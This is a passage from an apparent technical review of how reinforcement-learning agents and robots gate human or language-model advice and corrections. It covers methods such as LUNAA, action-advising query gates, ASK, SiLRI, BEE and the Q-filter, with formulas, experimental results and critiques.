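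Scherf and colleagues first tested the gate in a grid of 20 squares with a goal and fires. A simulated adviser gave advice for the first 20 episodes and was right in every square but one. The researchers compared LUNAA with an agent that used only the rising confidence q and so trusted advice equally in every state.

When the bad advice was a random choice among the wrong moves, consistency and hindsight were enough for LUNAA to learn significantly faster than both the comparison agent and an agent without advice. When the adviser always recommended the same wrong move, those two signals gave LUNAA no advantage over the comparison agent, and both learned more slowly than the agent without advice. Advice that never varies gets a perfect consistency score, and the agent can recognize the error in hindsight only after it has found something better. Another weakness is that the published pseudocode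 credits a recommendation with the episode's reward even if the agent rejected it, so bad advice can get credit for reward the agent earned by ignoring it.

Adding simulated behavioural cues solved the problem in the grid. With the cues wrong 5% of the time, LUNAA learned faster than all the alternatives. It still beat an agent with no adviser when the cues marked half of the correct advice as uncertain. Over-reliance did more harm in this task. When the cues marked half of the wrong advice as certain, LUNAA learned more slowly than the agent with no adviser.

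### Sorting objects with 28 people

Scherf and colleagues then had 28 people advise a robot that sorted objects into boxes. The correct box depended on the object's weight, which the robot could sense after lifting it but the person could not. In the first experiment, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, which encouraged people to sort by colour. Their advice was wrong more often when they chose a box than when they told the robot to approach or grasp an object. A single reliability estimate for all advice would hide this difference, and could lead the robot to reject good advice about grasping because of bad advice about boxes.

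The team replayed the recorded advice to learning agents for their first eight episodes. Using only consistency and hindsight, LUNAA learned significantly faster than an agent with state-independent trust and one without advice. Consistency could help even though people followed a stable rule, because the robot's state contained the object's weight but not its colour. Someone who sorted by colour could therefore recommend different boxes in what was, to the robot, the same state.

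This comparison did not use behavioural cues, and the evidence for them is mixed. In a later task, people judged whether objects filled with materials such as feathers, stones or screws were light, medium or heavy. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose the box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one, so hesitation did reflect doubt. But in the colour task without feedback, people were most often wrong when choosing a box, yet they answered slightly faster then (1.60 seconds) than when giving the other instructions (1.81 seconds). They had no reason to hesitate, because they did not know they had misunderstood the task. Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to exclude seven bearded participants because the software tracked their faces poorly.

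### Advice that carries its own uncertainty

An adviser could also report doubt directly. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents advice as an opinion with three parts that sum to 1: belief b that an action is beneficial, disbelief d, and uncertainty u, the part the adviser assigns to neither. An adviser who says "I don't know" has u = 1, which differs from believing the chances are even.

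Their tests use Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The adviser rates squares from −2 to +2, and the method converts each rating into an opinion about the moves that lead to that square. It then combines the opinion with the agent's policy before training starts. For an agent that gives a move probability p, the combination rule simplifies to

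$$p' = \frac{p\,(b+u)}{p\,(b+u) + (1-p)(d+u)}$$

followed by rescaling across the available moves.

Suppose the agent gives each of four moves a probability of 0.25, and the adviser warns that one leads into a hole. With u = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the rule lowers that move's probability to 0.143, or 0.16 after rescaling. With u = 0.833, the probability falls only to 0.217 before rescaling, and with u = 1 the policy does not change. With u = 0, the probability drops to zero, so a mistaken warning given with certainty would rule out a good move from the start.

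The rule multiplies the odds of the move by (b + u)/(d + u). In Advise, one "wrong" label multiplies the odds that an action is good by (1 − C)/C. A warning with u = 0.5 therefore changes the odds as much as a "wrong" label from a trainer who is right two times in three. In this rule, u has the same role as C, except that it can differ from state to state.

On a lake of 144 squares, the agent without advice collected an average total reward of 607 over 10,000 episodes. With one person's ratings of 10% of the squares, it collected 8,908 at u = 0, 4,727 at u = 0.4 and 1,908 at u = 0.8. With ratings of only 5% of the squares and u = 0.8, it collected 629, almost the same as without advice.

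Dagenais and David, rather than the adviser, set these values of u because they expected people to find it hard to put a number on their doubt. They applied each value to all of a person's advice, so the steep decline shows how much an agent loses by discounting mostly sound advice, but not whether uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice.

A further test did vary u by state. Two people each rated 10% of the squares, one from the starting corner and the other from the goal corner, and u grew with the distance between the adviser and the square. The agent collected 7,552. No run used the same ratings with a uniform u, so the gain from varying it is unknown. Distance is also a reasonable measure of doubt only if people know less about what is far away, and in the colour-sorting task people misunderstood something directly in front of them.

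### Learning whom to trust in a crowd

When an agent has several trainers, it can use their disagreements to estimate how reliable they are, without asking them how sure they are. Erskine and colleagues extended Advise to a crowd of four simulated trainers, whose labels were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their method estimates which actions are best from the labels and the agent's own policy, uses those estimates to judge each trainer, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A trainer with an estimated reliability below 0.5 is still useful, because the formula counts that trainer's labels in reverse.

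In a test with one trainer, estimating C worked well for true reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, although an agent that already had the correct value did better. The method assigns each trainer a single value for all states, so trainers like the colour sorters, who gave good advice about grasping and bad advice about boxes, would get an intermediate value that is wrong for both.

Erskine and colleagues instead treat states differently by choosing which actions to ask about. After an episode, the agent requests labels for the actions whose merit is most uncertain, given its experience and earlier labels. They tested this on insulin dosing in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. For a virtual adolescent, blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 45.7% of the time during training without feedback, 69.6% with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 75.6% with labels on the most uncertain ones. In a taxi-driving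 game, the two ways of choosing actions performed almost identically. The team suggests that when many routes are acceptable, an agent can be uncertain between equally good actions, and it then learns little from a label.

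## Asking for advice when the agent is uncertain

Erskine and colleagues' agent chose its questions after an episode ended. An agent that needs help with its next move has to decide immediately whether to ask, without knowing if harder states lie ahead.

Choosing when to ask is the central problem in action advising, where a student agent gets a limited amount of advice from a trained teacher. Torrey and Taylor introduced the framework in 2013 with a teacher that decided when to step in. The teacher had to watch the student constantly and could not see what it had already learned, so later methods let the student decide when to ask, using a query gate. One early gate counted visits to each state, which does not work in a video game where almost every screen is new.

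### Ways to spend a budget

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* compares the main alternatives to counting. The uncertainty rule adds learned noise to the last layer of the student's network and asks more often when this noise makes the value of its preferred action vary widely. The novelty rule uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers, G(s). The second learns to reproduce that list, and its error is

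$$n(s) = \lVert \hat{G}(s) - G(s)\rVert^2$$

The error is small in states like those the second network has trained on and large elsewhere. The student asks with probability n(s)/η, capped at 1, where η is a threshold the designer sets.

The experiments included five simplified Atari games, with 50,000 questions available over 1.5 million steps.

| Rule | When the student asks | Average final score relative to early asking |
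|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | −35.0% |
| Early | At every step until the budget runs out | 0 |
| Random | At about half of all steps until the budget runs out | +5.6% |
| Uncertainty | More often when its value estimate is unstable | +9.7% |
| State novelty | More often in states unlike those it has trained on | +17.0% |
| Advice novelty | More often in states unlike those where it has had advice | +20.3% |

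The averages combine games with very different results. Random asking scored 33% below early asking in Asterix and 45% above it in Breakout, where the agent often has nothing to do while the ball travels. The team also tuned the thresholds of the last three rules separately for each game, which a designer could not do for a task that allows no trial runs.

An experiment in a small maze shows how the advice-novelty rule differs from the uncertainty and novelty rules. The student had 100,000 steps to learn a route past pits to a distant goal. The uncertainty and novelty rules both worked when the teacher was present from the start, but both failed when the teacher arrived only after 25,000 steps, because the gate's signal led the student to under-use it. By then the student had settled on a poor policy, its uncertainty had fallen and the states were no longer new to it, so it ignored a teacher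 that knew the shortest path. The advice-novelty rule trains the second network only on states in which the teacher has advised, so a state stays novel until the student has had help there, and the student using this rule did learn from the late teacher.

### Why a beginner's doubt misleads

The late teacher shows a problem with relying on uncertainty after the student has learned something, but uncertainty is also a poor guide before then. An untrained network's estimates depend on its random starting weights, so differences in uncertainty between states reveal little about the task. Wei, Liu and colleagues argue in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such estimates lead students to ask for advice in too narrow a range of states. A student with a replay buffer may also train on advice long after receiving it. Until then, its uncertainty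 in that state barely changes, so it may ask for the same advice again.

Even an accurate measure of uncertainty doesn't show how serious a mistake would be. A student may be only slightly unsure in a state where a mistake ends the game. *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning* proposes that, before training starts, a person mark the regions where choosing the correct action matters most. The student then combines these hints with its usual rule for asking. This shifts some of the work to a person who already understands the task. The paper reports better use of advice in two environments.

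### Reusing advice

A student can also make a limited advice budget last longer by learning to predict what the teacher would recommend. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) trains a separate network on the states in which the student asked for advice and the answers it received. The network uses dropout, which switches off a random share of its units on each pass. The student runs the same state through the network 100 times and measures how much the outputs vary. If the variation is below a threshold, the student treats the state as familiar and may copy the predicted advice.

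In three Atari games, the student asked for 10,000 pieces of advice at the start, about 0.3% of its 3 million steps, and then reused advice between 67,000 and 105,000 times. In Pong, its final score was 13.4, compared with 6.7 when it asked early but didn't reuse advice, and −2.8 without a teacher. In Freeway, reuse raised the score only from 30.4 to 31.3.

The copied advice was often wrong. It matched the teacher's real choice 85% of the time in Freeway, 68% in Pong and 54% in Enduro, a racing game with long episodes. Every error came in a state that had passed the familiarity test, so low uncertainty did not guarantee correct advice. The errors did little damage because the student used copied advice in only about half of its episodes, and only at steps where it would otherwise have moved at random. A looser threshold would let the student reuse more advice, but it would also cause more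 errors and give the student less varied experience to learn from.

*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) also uses the teacher model to decide when to ask for advice. The student asks the teacher when the model is uncertain and copies the model's action when it is confident. The method automatically sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the model's uncertainty on the advised states it classifies correctly. The student keeps reusing advice long after it has stopped exploring at random.

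In the game Q\*bert, a student with no teacher scored 3,155, higher than early asking (2,278) or random asking (2,529). The new method scored 3,814, and about 93% of its copies were correct. Most of this gain came from the longer period of reuse, since early asking with the same longer period scored 3,764. Each method had only three runs, so the evidence that the new asking rule itself helps is weak.

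A gate that depends only on the teacher model will also ask for advice in states the student has already mastered, if the teacher has never advised there. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) separated the decision to ask from the decision to copy. The student asks for advice when it is uncertain and copies the teacher model when that model is confident. To their surprise, this did not outperform the earlier reuse methods.

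### A7: asking by comparing states

Wei and colleagues' method, A7, takes the asking decision away from both the student's value estimates and the teacher model. A separate network learns to describe states by predicting the description of the next state from the current one and the student's action. It trains on states the student actually visits, so it adapts to the student's experience without inheriting errors in its value estimates. The student compares each new state's description with the average of those stored so far and asks if the difference is large relative to recent differences. (The paper calls this a cosine distance, but the printed formula is a dot product, which normally increases with similarity.)

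A7 also reuses advice through a teacher model and gives the student an extra reward for following it, so the advice affects learning directly as well as the current action. The reward is larger in less familiar states and shrinks over time.

The team measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. In Freeway, A7 scored 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the method of Sahir and colleagues and 0.62 for a student without advice. In Pong, A7 scored only slightly higher than the method of Sahir and colleagues, 0.62 to 0.61. A7 had the largest area in all eight environments, but these results do not show how much its query gate contributed, because most of the methods it was compared with did not reuse advice, and A7 did worse when the team removed either the asking rule or the extra reward. A7 also still depends on early asking, because it asks continuously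 at the beginning to collect varied states for its network.

### ASK: consulting a language model

In these methods the teacher helps a student learn. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a policy that has finished training and meets unfamiliar situations. Its method, Adaptive Safety through Knowledge (ASK), consults a language model when the policy's uncertainty crosses a threshold and follows the answer, without further training the policy or the language model. The threshold therefore acts as both a query gate and an action gate.

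ASK runs each state s through the policy N = 100 times with dropout. Let p_i(a|s) be the probability of action a on pass i, and p̄(a|s) the average over all passes. The first uncertainty formula measures how much the passes disagree:

$$U_e(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a|s)\log\frac{p_i(a|s)}{\bar p(a|s)}$$

This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and which more training data could reduce. The second measures how undecided each pass is on its own:

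$$U_a(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a|s)\log p_i(a|s)$$

This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the situation itself, so more data would not remove it. ASK consults the language model if U_e + U_a is at least τ. The prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, the contents of nearby squares and the policy's preferred action.

The test environment was FrozenLake, the grid game that Dagenais and David used, here without slippery ice. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and falling into a hole or running out of time earns 0. The advisers were seven Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One set of tests used new maps of the size the policy had trained on. The other used smaller maps than the 8×8 ones the policy had trained on.

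| Adviser's parameters (billions) | Best τ, averaged over 6×6 to 8×8 maps | Reward on new 8×8 maps | Reward on 4×4 maps after 8×8 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 72 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

ASK brought no real gain on familiar map sizes. But on 4×4 maps, the two largest advisers raised the reward from 0 to 0.95, and on 7×7 maps they still reached 0.58 and 0.68.

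Language models acting alone scored close to zero on the test maps of familiar sizes, and Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the policy and the adviser succeed only in combination. But the language models alone scored as high as 0.80 on a separate set of 6×6 maps. This gap is hard to explain because the models had trained on neither set. The prompt also required a single action with no explanation, so the scores do not measure what these models could do if allowed to reason first, or what newer models can do.

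The 0.95 is also weak evidence for gating. In every transfer test, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step, so the language model made every decision, given the policy's suggestion. A rule of always asking would have produced the same result. Testing the language model on the 4×4 maps without the policy's suggestion would show whether the policy contributed anything, but that comparison is missing.

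### What the total uncertainty leaves out

Adding the two formulas cancels the individual passes and leaves only their average:

$$U_e(s)+U_a(s) = -\sum_a \bar p(a|s)\log \bar p(a|s)$$

Suppose there are two passes and two plausible moves. In one state, the first pass gives the moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. In another state, both passes give each move a probability of 0.5.

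| Passes | U_e | U_a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the first state, each pass gives one action a fairly high probability, but the action differs between passes, which suggests that the policy has not learned what to do. In the second, every pass gives two actions about the same probability, as may happen when two routes to the goal are equally short. Help is valuable in the first state and may be pointless in the second, but the total uncertainty is the same in both, so no threshold on it can separate them. Monteiro and colleagues defend asking in both cases because a language model's general knowledge could break a tie. Asking does no harm if the adviser picks one of the two good moves, but a weak adviser may pick a third that leads into a hole. Using U_e alone would separate the two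 states, but it would still miss the confident mistakes that Xue and colleagues warn about.

### The adviser's quality is hidden in the threshold

The mid-sized advisers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, worked best with average thresholds above 0.9. Two equally likely moves give a total of 0.69, so with these thresholds the gate stays shut in both states above. It opens only when the policy spreads its probability over at least three of the four moves. With the 72-billion-parameter adviser's average threshold of 0.48, the gate would open in both states.

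The policies were the same for every adviser, so their uncertainty cannot explain these differences. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the high thresholds to unreliable advice that the gate has to suppress. On the 8×8 maps used for tuning, the agent clearly relied too much on the 3-billion-parameter model, and consulting it cut the reward from 0.75 to 0.48.

A low threshold does not always mean good advice. The 1.5-billion-parameter adviser had an average threshold of 0.54, but on the test maps of familiar sizes it repeated the suggestion in its prompt and never changed the policy's action, so consulting it often was harmless. The smallest adviser almost never disagreed with the policy on these maps either, so its high threshold of 0.97 probably means little. The exact values are also uncertain because the search tried only ten thresholds for each adviser and map size.

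In the two-outcome game, deferring was better when the person's error rate e was below the robot's own chance of error, 1 − p. ASK has a rough measure of 1 − p but none of e, so whoever tunes the gate has to account for the adviser's error rate when setting τ. A single τ for all states works well only if the adviser is about equally reliable in all of them, and τ has to change when the adviser does. If a team replaced the 72-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion one and kept τ at 0.48, the threshold would be far below the weaker model's best average τ of 1.08, and the agent would follow that model in many states where the policy did better alone. Some coding agents instead use reward to learn when to ask, so the quality of the answers affects the gate.

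A threshold can also be so high that the agent fails to consult a good adviser. On one set of 7×7 maps, the policy trained on 8×8 maps never consulted the 32-billion-parameter model and earned no reward. On another set of 7×7 maps, it consulted the model at every step and earned 0.58.

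## SiLRI and BEE: following people where their corrections agree

ASK relies on the policy's uncertainty, while SiLRI and BEE, two methods for training robot arms, estimate how consistently people correct the robot in each state. They keep the policy close to people's actions only where those actions agree. Both are update gates and build on HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), the system Luo and colleagues used to train the RAM-card robot.

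### HIL-SERL: corrections as data

HIL-SERL has no imitation loss, so a correction influences the policy only through the critic. That influence is large because half of every training batch comes from the buffer of human data. If that buffer holds 2,000 steps and the robot's buffer holds 20,000, the learner draws each human step about ten times as often as each robot step. The split stays even whether the corrections were good or bad.

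With this simple design, HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% of trials on every task that Luo and colleagues tried, while policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7%. It also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds on average against 9.6. Live corrections were essential on the harder tasks. When the team gave the robot 200 demonstrations but never intervened, success fell to 48% on the RAM card and to 0% on a car dashboard part that two arms had to lift and fit. DAPG, a method that pulls the policy's actions towards the demonstrations, succeeded in only 8% and 18% of trials on these two tasks.

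### SiLRI: a limit set by people's spread

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue for bringing imitation back, but only in some states. A critic's estimates are unreliable early in training, so the robot learns more from copying people than from the critic in states where people are dependable. In other states, copying can limit the robot to its operator's skill level.

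To find out where people are dependable, the team recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. People moved the arm in nearly the same way when picking the knot up, but their movements scattered where the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions), turns this pattern into a limit on the policy:

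$$\lVert \mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)$$

The left side is the distance between the policy's action and the average human action in state s. On the right, σ_β(s) is the standard deviation of human actions in that state, and the constant κ sets how tight the limit is.

Suppose κ = 1 and the policy's action is 0.1 away from the human average. If people's actions have a spread of 0.02 while picking up the knot, that deviation is five times the limit. If their spread is 0.3 near the hook, the same deviation is well within the limit, and the policy can follow the critic.

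SiLRI enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it. Each state has its own limit, so it also needs its own multiplier, λ(s), which comes from one of the four neural networks that SiLRI trains.

The behaviour network estimates the average and spread of people's actions in each state, including states in which nobody has intervened. It learns to assign high probability to the actions people took in demonstrations and interventions. It trains for 500 steps on the 20 demonstrations before the robot starts, then for 50 more steps each time people add 50 new samples. Zhao and colleagues keep these updates infrequent because the estimated spread can otherwise shrink to almost nothing.

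The critic learns from evenly split batches, as in HIL-SERL. Success earns 10, and every other step costs 0.05.

The policy network minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\lVert\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

With λ(s) = 0, the policy follows the critic alone. With λ(s) = 1, the critic's term and the imitation loss have equal weight, and with λ(s) = 4, the imitation loss has 80% of the weight. This has the same form as the gate of Weihs and colleagues, with imitation weight w = λ/(1 + λ).

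The multiplier network raises λ(s) when

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\rVert^2 > 6\,\sigma_\beta(s)+0.1$$

and lowers it otherwise. It learns 100 times more slowly than the other networks, because λ(s) has no upper bound and can grow large enough to destabilise training.

Unlike the formal limit, this working rule compares a squared distance with the spread, sets κ to 6 (the number of action dimensions) and adds a slack of 0.1. A deviation of 0.1 now passes in both example states. The policy can be up to 0.47 away from the human average when the spread is 0.02, and up to 1.38 away when it is 0.3, on a scale where each part of the action runs from −1 to 1. A fifteenfold increase in spread only triples the permitted distance, so people's consistency still affects the gate, but much less sharply than under the formal limit.

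In a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1, so the robot at first mostly copied people. The multiplier later settled at around 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the weight, so the robot ended up mostly following the critic.

### How SiLRI performed

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, including folding a rag, inserting a USB plug and placing bread. Each training run lasted 40 to 65 minutes. They report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, 18 minutes sooner. In the cabinet task, SiLRI needed about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL about 35.

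The team then tested the trained policies on four tasks, with 15 trials per task in each of two conditions. In the disturbed condition, someone moved the object while the robot was approaching or pushing it. HG-DAgger learns only by imitating demonstrations and corrections, while ConRFT fine-tunes a pretrained robot model using reward and a fixed weight on imitation.

| Success, undisturbed / disturbed (%) | SiLRI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ConRFT |
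|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 100 / 93 | 93 / 33 | 93 / 7 | 100 / 47 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 67 / 47 | 27 / 20 | 53 / 27 | 47 / 27 |
| Hang the knot | 100 / 53 | 0 / 0 | 53 / 27 | 0 / 0 |
| Pick up a spoon | 87 / 80 | 47 / 27 | 87 / 27 | 87 / 60 |

With 15 trials, one success changes a score by almost 7 points, so only the large gaps are informative. The largest gap is on the knot task, where people's actions were inconsistent. During training on it, HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 40% as operators added more imperfect interventions.

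HIL-SERL scored zero in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues but had a perfect record in those of Luo and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to workspace size. They moved objects by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and left the arm free to rotate, whereas they say earlier experiments kept the movement below 10 centimetres. A robot that learns mainly from its critic has far more to explore in the larger space.

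To see which parts of SiLRI mattered, the team removed them one at a time in the bin task. Without the imitation loss, the robot learned about as well but took roughly 13 minutes longer. With λ fixed at 0.5 everywhere, it started just as fast, but its performance fell as imperfect interventions accumulated.

That second result supports varying the weight, but not necessarily by state. SiLRI's multiplier also falls over time, and a schedule that lowered λ equally in all states might have prevented the late drop. The team did not try replacing σ_β(s) with a constant, which would have shown whether people's consistency is a useful signal. The multiplier would still have differed between states, because the policy strays further from people's actions in some states than in others.

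Results from an outside test were less favourable to SiLRI. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran SiLRI, HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks, with 60 trials per task. SiLRI beat HIL-SERL at pushing a block (55% to 17%), unscrewing a cap (37% to 2%) and, narrowly, assembling gears (10% to 7%). Both scored 0% at inserting a plug and routing cables. HG-DAgger outperformed both on all five tasks, scoring 87%, 77%, 38%, 5% and 5% in the same order.

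The *ReF-HIL* team's method scored at least 92% on every task. It drops the imitation loss whenever the policy's action is within a learned region around people's actions, and the team argues that a lasting imitation penalty prevents a policy from improving on its teacher. When they added such a penalty inside the region for the cable task, success after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, with one training run per version. But too much imitation probably doesn't explain SiLRI's low scores, since HG-DAgger only imitates and scored higher. The team also had to adapt SiLRI to a new robot and may not have found its best settings.

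### BEE: a separate tolerance for each dimension

SiLRI averages the spreads of all the action's dimensions into one number for the state. *BEE* instead gives each dimension its own tolerance.

BEE starts with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The team fine-tunes the VLA on demonstrations of the task, then freezes it. In each state, the VLA proposes an action and a small policy network adjusts it. A separate correction model predicts how a person would change the proposal and how much such changes vary in each dimension.

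Let a_i be the robot's action in dimension i, â_i the predicted human correction, and σ_i its predicted standard deviation. Over D dimensions, BEE measures the robot's deviation as

$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_i-\hat a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Each state has a multiplier that rises when ρ exceeds a fixed bound and falls otherwise. The policy's loss combines the critic's value, the multiplier times ρ, and a constant pull towards the VLA's proposal.

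Suppose a robot plugging in a charger is off by 0.1 both sideways and forward, and people's corrections have a spread of 0.05 sideways and 0.5 forward. The sideways error contributes (0.1/0.05)² = 4 and the forward error (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04. Their average is 2.02, and 99% of it comes from the sideways error. An ordinary squared distance would count both errors equally.

In its phone-charging experiment, BEE used a bound of 0.3 and treated any predicted variance below 0.02 as 0.02. This floor reduces the sideways contribution in this example from 4 to 0.5, and ρ from 2.02 to 0.27, just inside the bound. Like SiLRI's slack, the floor stops very consistent corrections from determining the robot's action almost exactly.

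In the phone-charging task, the spread of real corrections was about three times as large for the arm's most variable joint as for its most consistent one. A uniform measure put the most pressure on a joint that people corrected inconsistently, while BEE's measure shifted it to the joint they corrected most consistently.

The experiments compared BEE with RLT and DSRL, two other ways of improving a frozen VLA. RLT also trains a small policy on top of the VLA and uses human corrections, but it stores each correction as though the VLA had proposed it. DSRL steers the VLA by choosing its random input and doesn't use human corrections. All methods had the same total number of robot episodes, and each score comes from 60 trials. The intervention rate is the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot.

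| Task | VLA alone: success (%) | DSRL: success (%) | RLT: success (%) | BEE: success (%) | RLT: interventions (%) | BEE: interventions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a phone | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Hang a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Align a cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
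| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 | 49.0 | 30.5 |

BEE had the highest success rate on every task. Its intervention rate was lower than RLT's on the three real tasks and slightly higher on the simulated one. The phone and cloth scores cover only the final, precise phase of each task. RLT also reached 96.7% at phone charging when it had about three times as much online data, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster.

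These comparisons change several things at once. A narrower test changed only one part of BEE, replacing the separate tolerances with a single limit per state. This version did as well as BEE at phone charging, where the VLA was already good, but much worse at hanging the snack packet. This is more direct evidence for using consistency than SiLRI's ablations provide, although it comes from only one task.

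The correction model also needs the VLA's proposal as an input. When the team removed that input, the robot did worse at hanging the packet than it did with no correction model. A person may always guide the packet to the same position, but the size of the correction depends on where the VLA was about to put it. Without the proposal, the model treats variation in the VLA as inconsistency in the person.

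In the paper's appendix, SiLRI and HIL-SERL both scored 0% at hanging the packet and placing the bowl, with people in control for over 90% of training. But both learned their policies from scratch within a few dozen episodes, whereas BEE started with a VLA fine-tuned on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether BEE's gate is better than SiLRI's. The comparison with DAgger, which imitates people's corrections, is more useful because it started from the same VLA as BEE. DAgger lowered the VLA's success at phone charging from 90% to 63%.

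### When people agree on the wrong action

Consistent corrections can still be wrong. Suppose an operator stops a plug 0.2 short of the best position on average, with a spread of 0.02. Under SiLRI's formal limit with κ = 1, the policy may move at most 0.02 from the operator's average, so it must stop at least 0.18 short. A less consistent operator, with the same average but a spread of 0.3, would do less harm because the policy could reach the best position. SiLRI's looser working rule would let the policy reach it in both cases, but a larger bias could still prevent this.

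Reward does not reliably fix this problem. The critic may learn that a position outside the limit is better, but the multiplier keeps rising while the policy stays there, until the penalty outweighs the gain in estimated value. BEE's multiplier works the same way.

People may well make consistent errors, as those who sorted by colour in the study by Scherf and colleagues did. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) simulates a person who wants a robot to carry a cup closer to the table but also tends to pull the cup towards her body. When the robot learned from every aspect of her corrections, it at first inferred that she wanted the cup near her, and she had to undo this. She had to correct it for 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when it learned about only one aspect at a time.

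A bias does less harm if each correction still improves on what the robot was doing. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) simulated people who made this kind of biased correction, and its method for estimating their preferences remained effective. However, that method tracks uncertainty about what the person wants and does not require the robot to stay close to the corrections.

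Real people's corrections can be worse than what the robot eventually learns. *Q-OIL* recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for a total of about 40,000 steps of human control. A separately trained critic scored the final policy's actions at least as high as the human actions in the same states. The team attributes the gap largely to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, so it does not prove that people share a bad habit.

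A gate based on agreement has the opposite problem when people use different strategies. If half of the corrections go left around an obstacle and half go right, their spread is large even though all of them are good. SiLRI would loosen its limit and make too little use of good guidance. It also models human behaviour as a distribution with a single peak, so the average action it pulls the policy towards could lead straight into the obstacle.

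Neither SiLRI's experiments nor BEE's test what happens when people are consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing the block; the skilled operator took 99 steps per successful episode and the unskilled one took 125. Across the two training runs, SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% late in training, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, with a lower confidence bound that fell to 40%. But the unskilled operator could have been slower because of scattered errors, which SiLRI is designed to handle, so the comparison doesn't show how it performs under a steady bias. BEE's team checked that the correction model predicts what people do, but a model that had learned a shared mistake would also pass that check. A direct test would have an operator add the same offset to every correction and measure whether the policy learns to ignore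 it.

Mo and colleagues include SiLRI among their baselines. Their own gate depends on the critic's comparison of the correction with the robot's current action, so reward can reduce a correction's weight even when people's corrections agree.

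## OHP-RL: following a correction while it beats the robot's own action

People may agree on an action because they share a skill or because they share a bad habit, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. Comparing the critic's reward-based value estimates for the human's action and the robot's can, at least in principle, distinguish the two. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used this comparison as a gate, called the Q-filter, in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*.

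They trained a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrations were imperfect. People sometimes dropped blocks while stacking them, and in a task that involved sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. Copying every step would tie the robot to these mistakes, so the imitation loss includes a demonstrated action only if the critic's estimate for it is higher than for the policy's own action:

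$$L_{BC}=\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the Q-filter is a binary update gate. As the policy improves, the condition fails in more states, and imitation stops in those states without a schedule.

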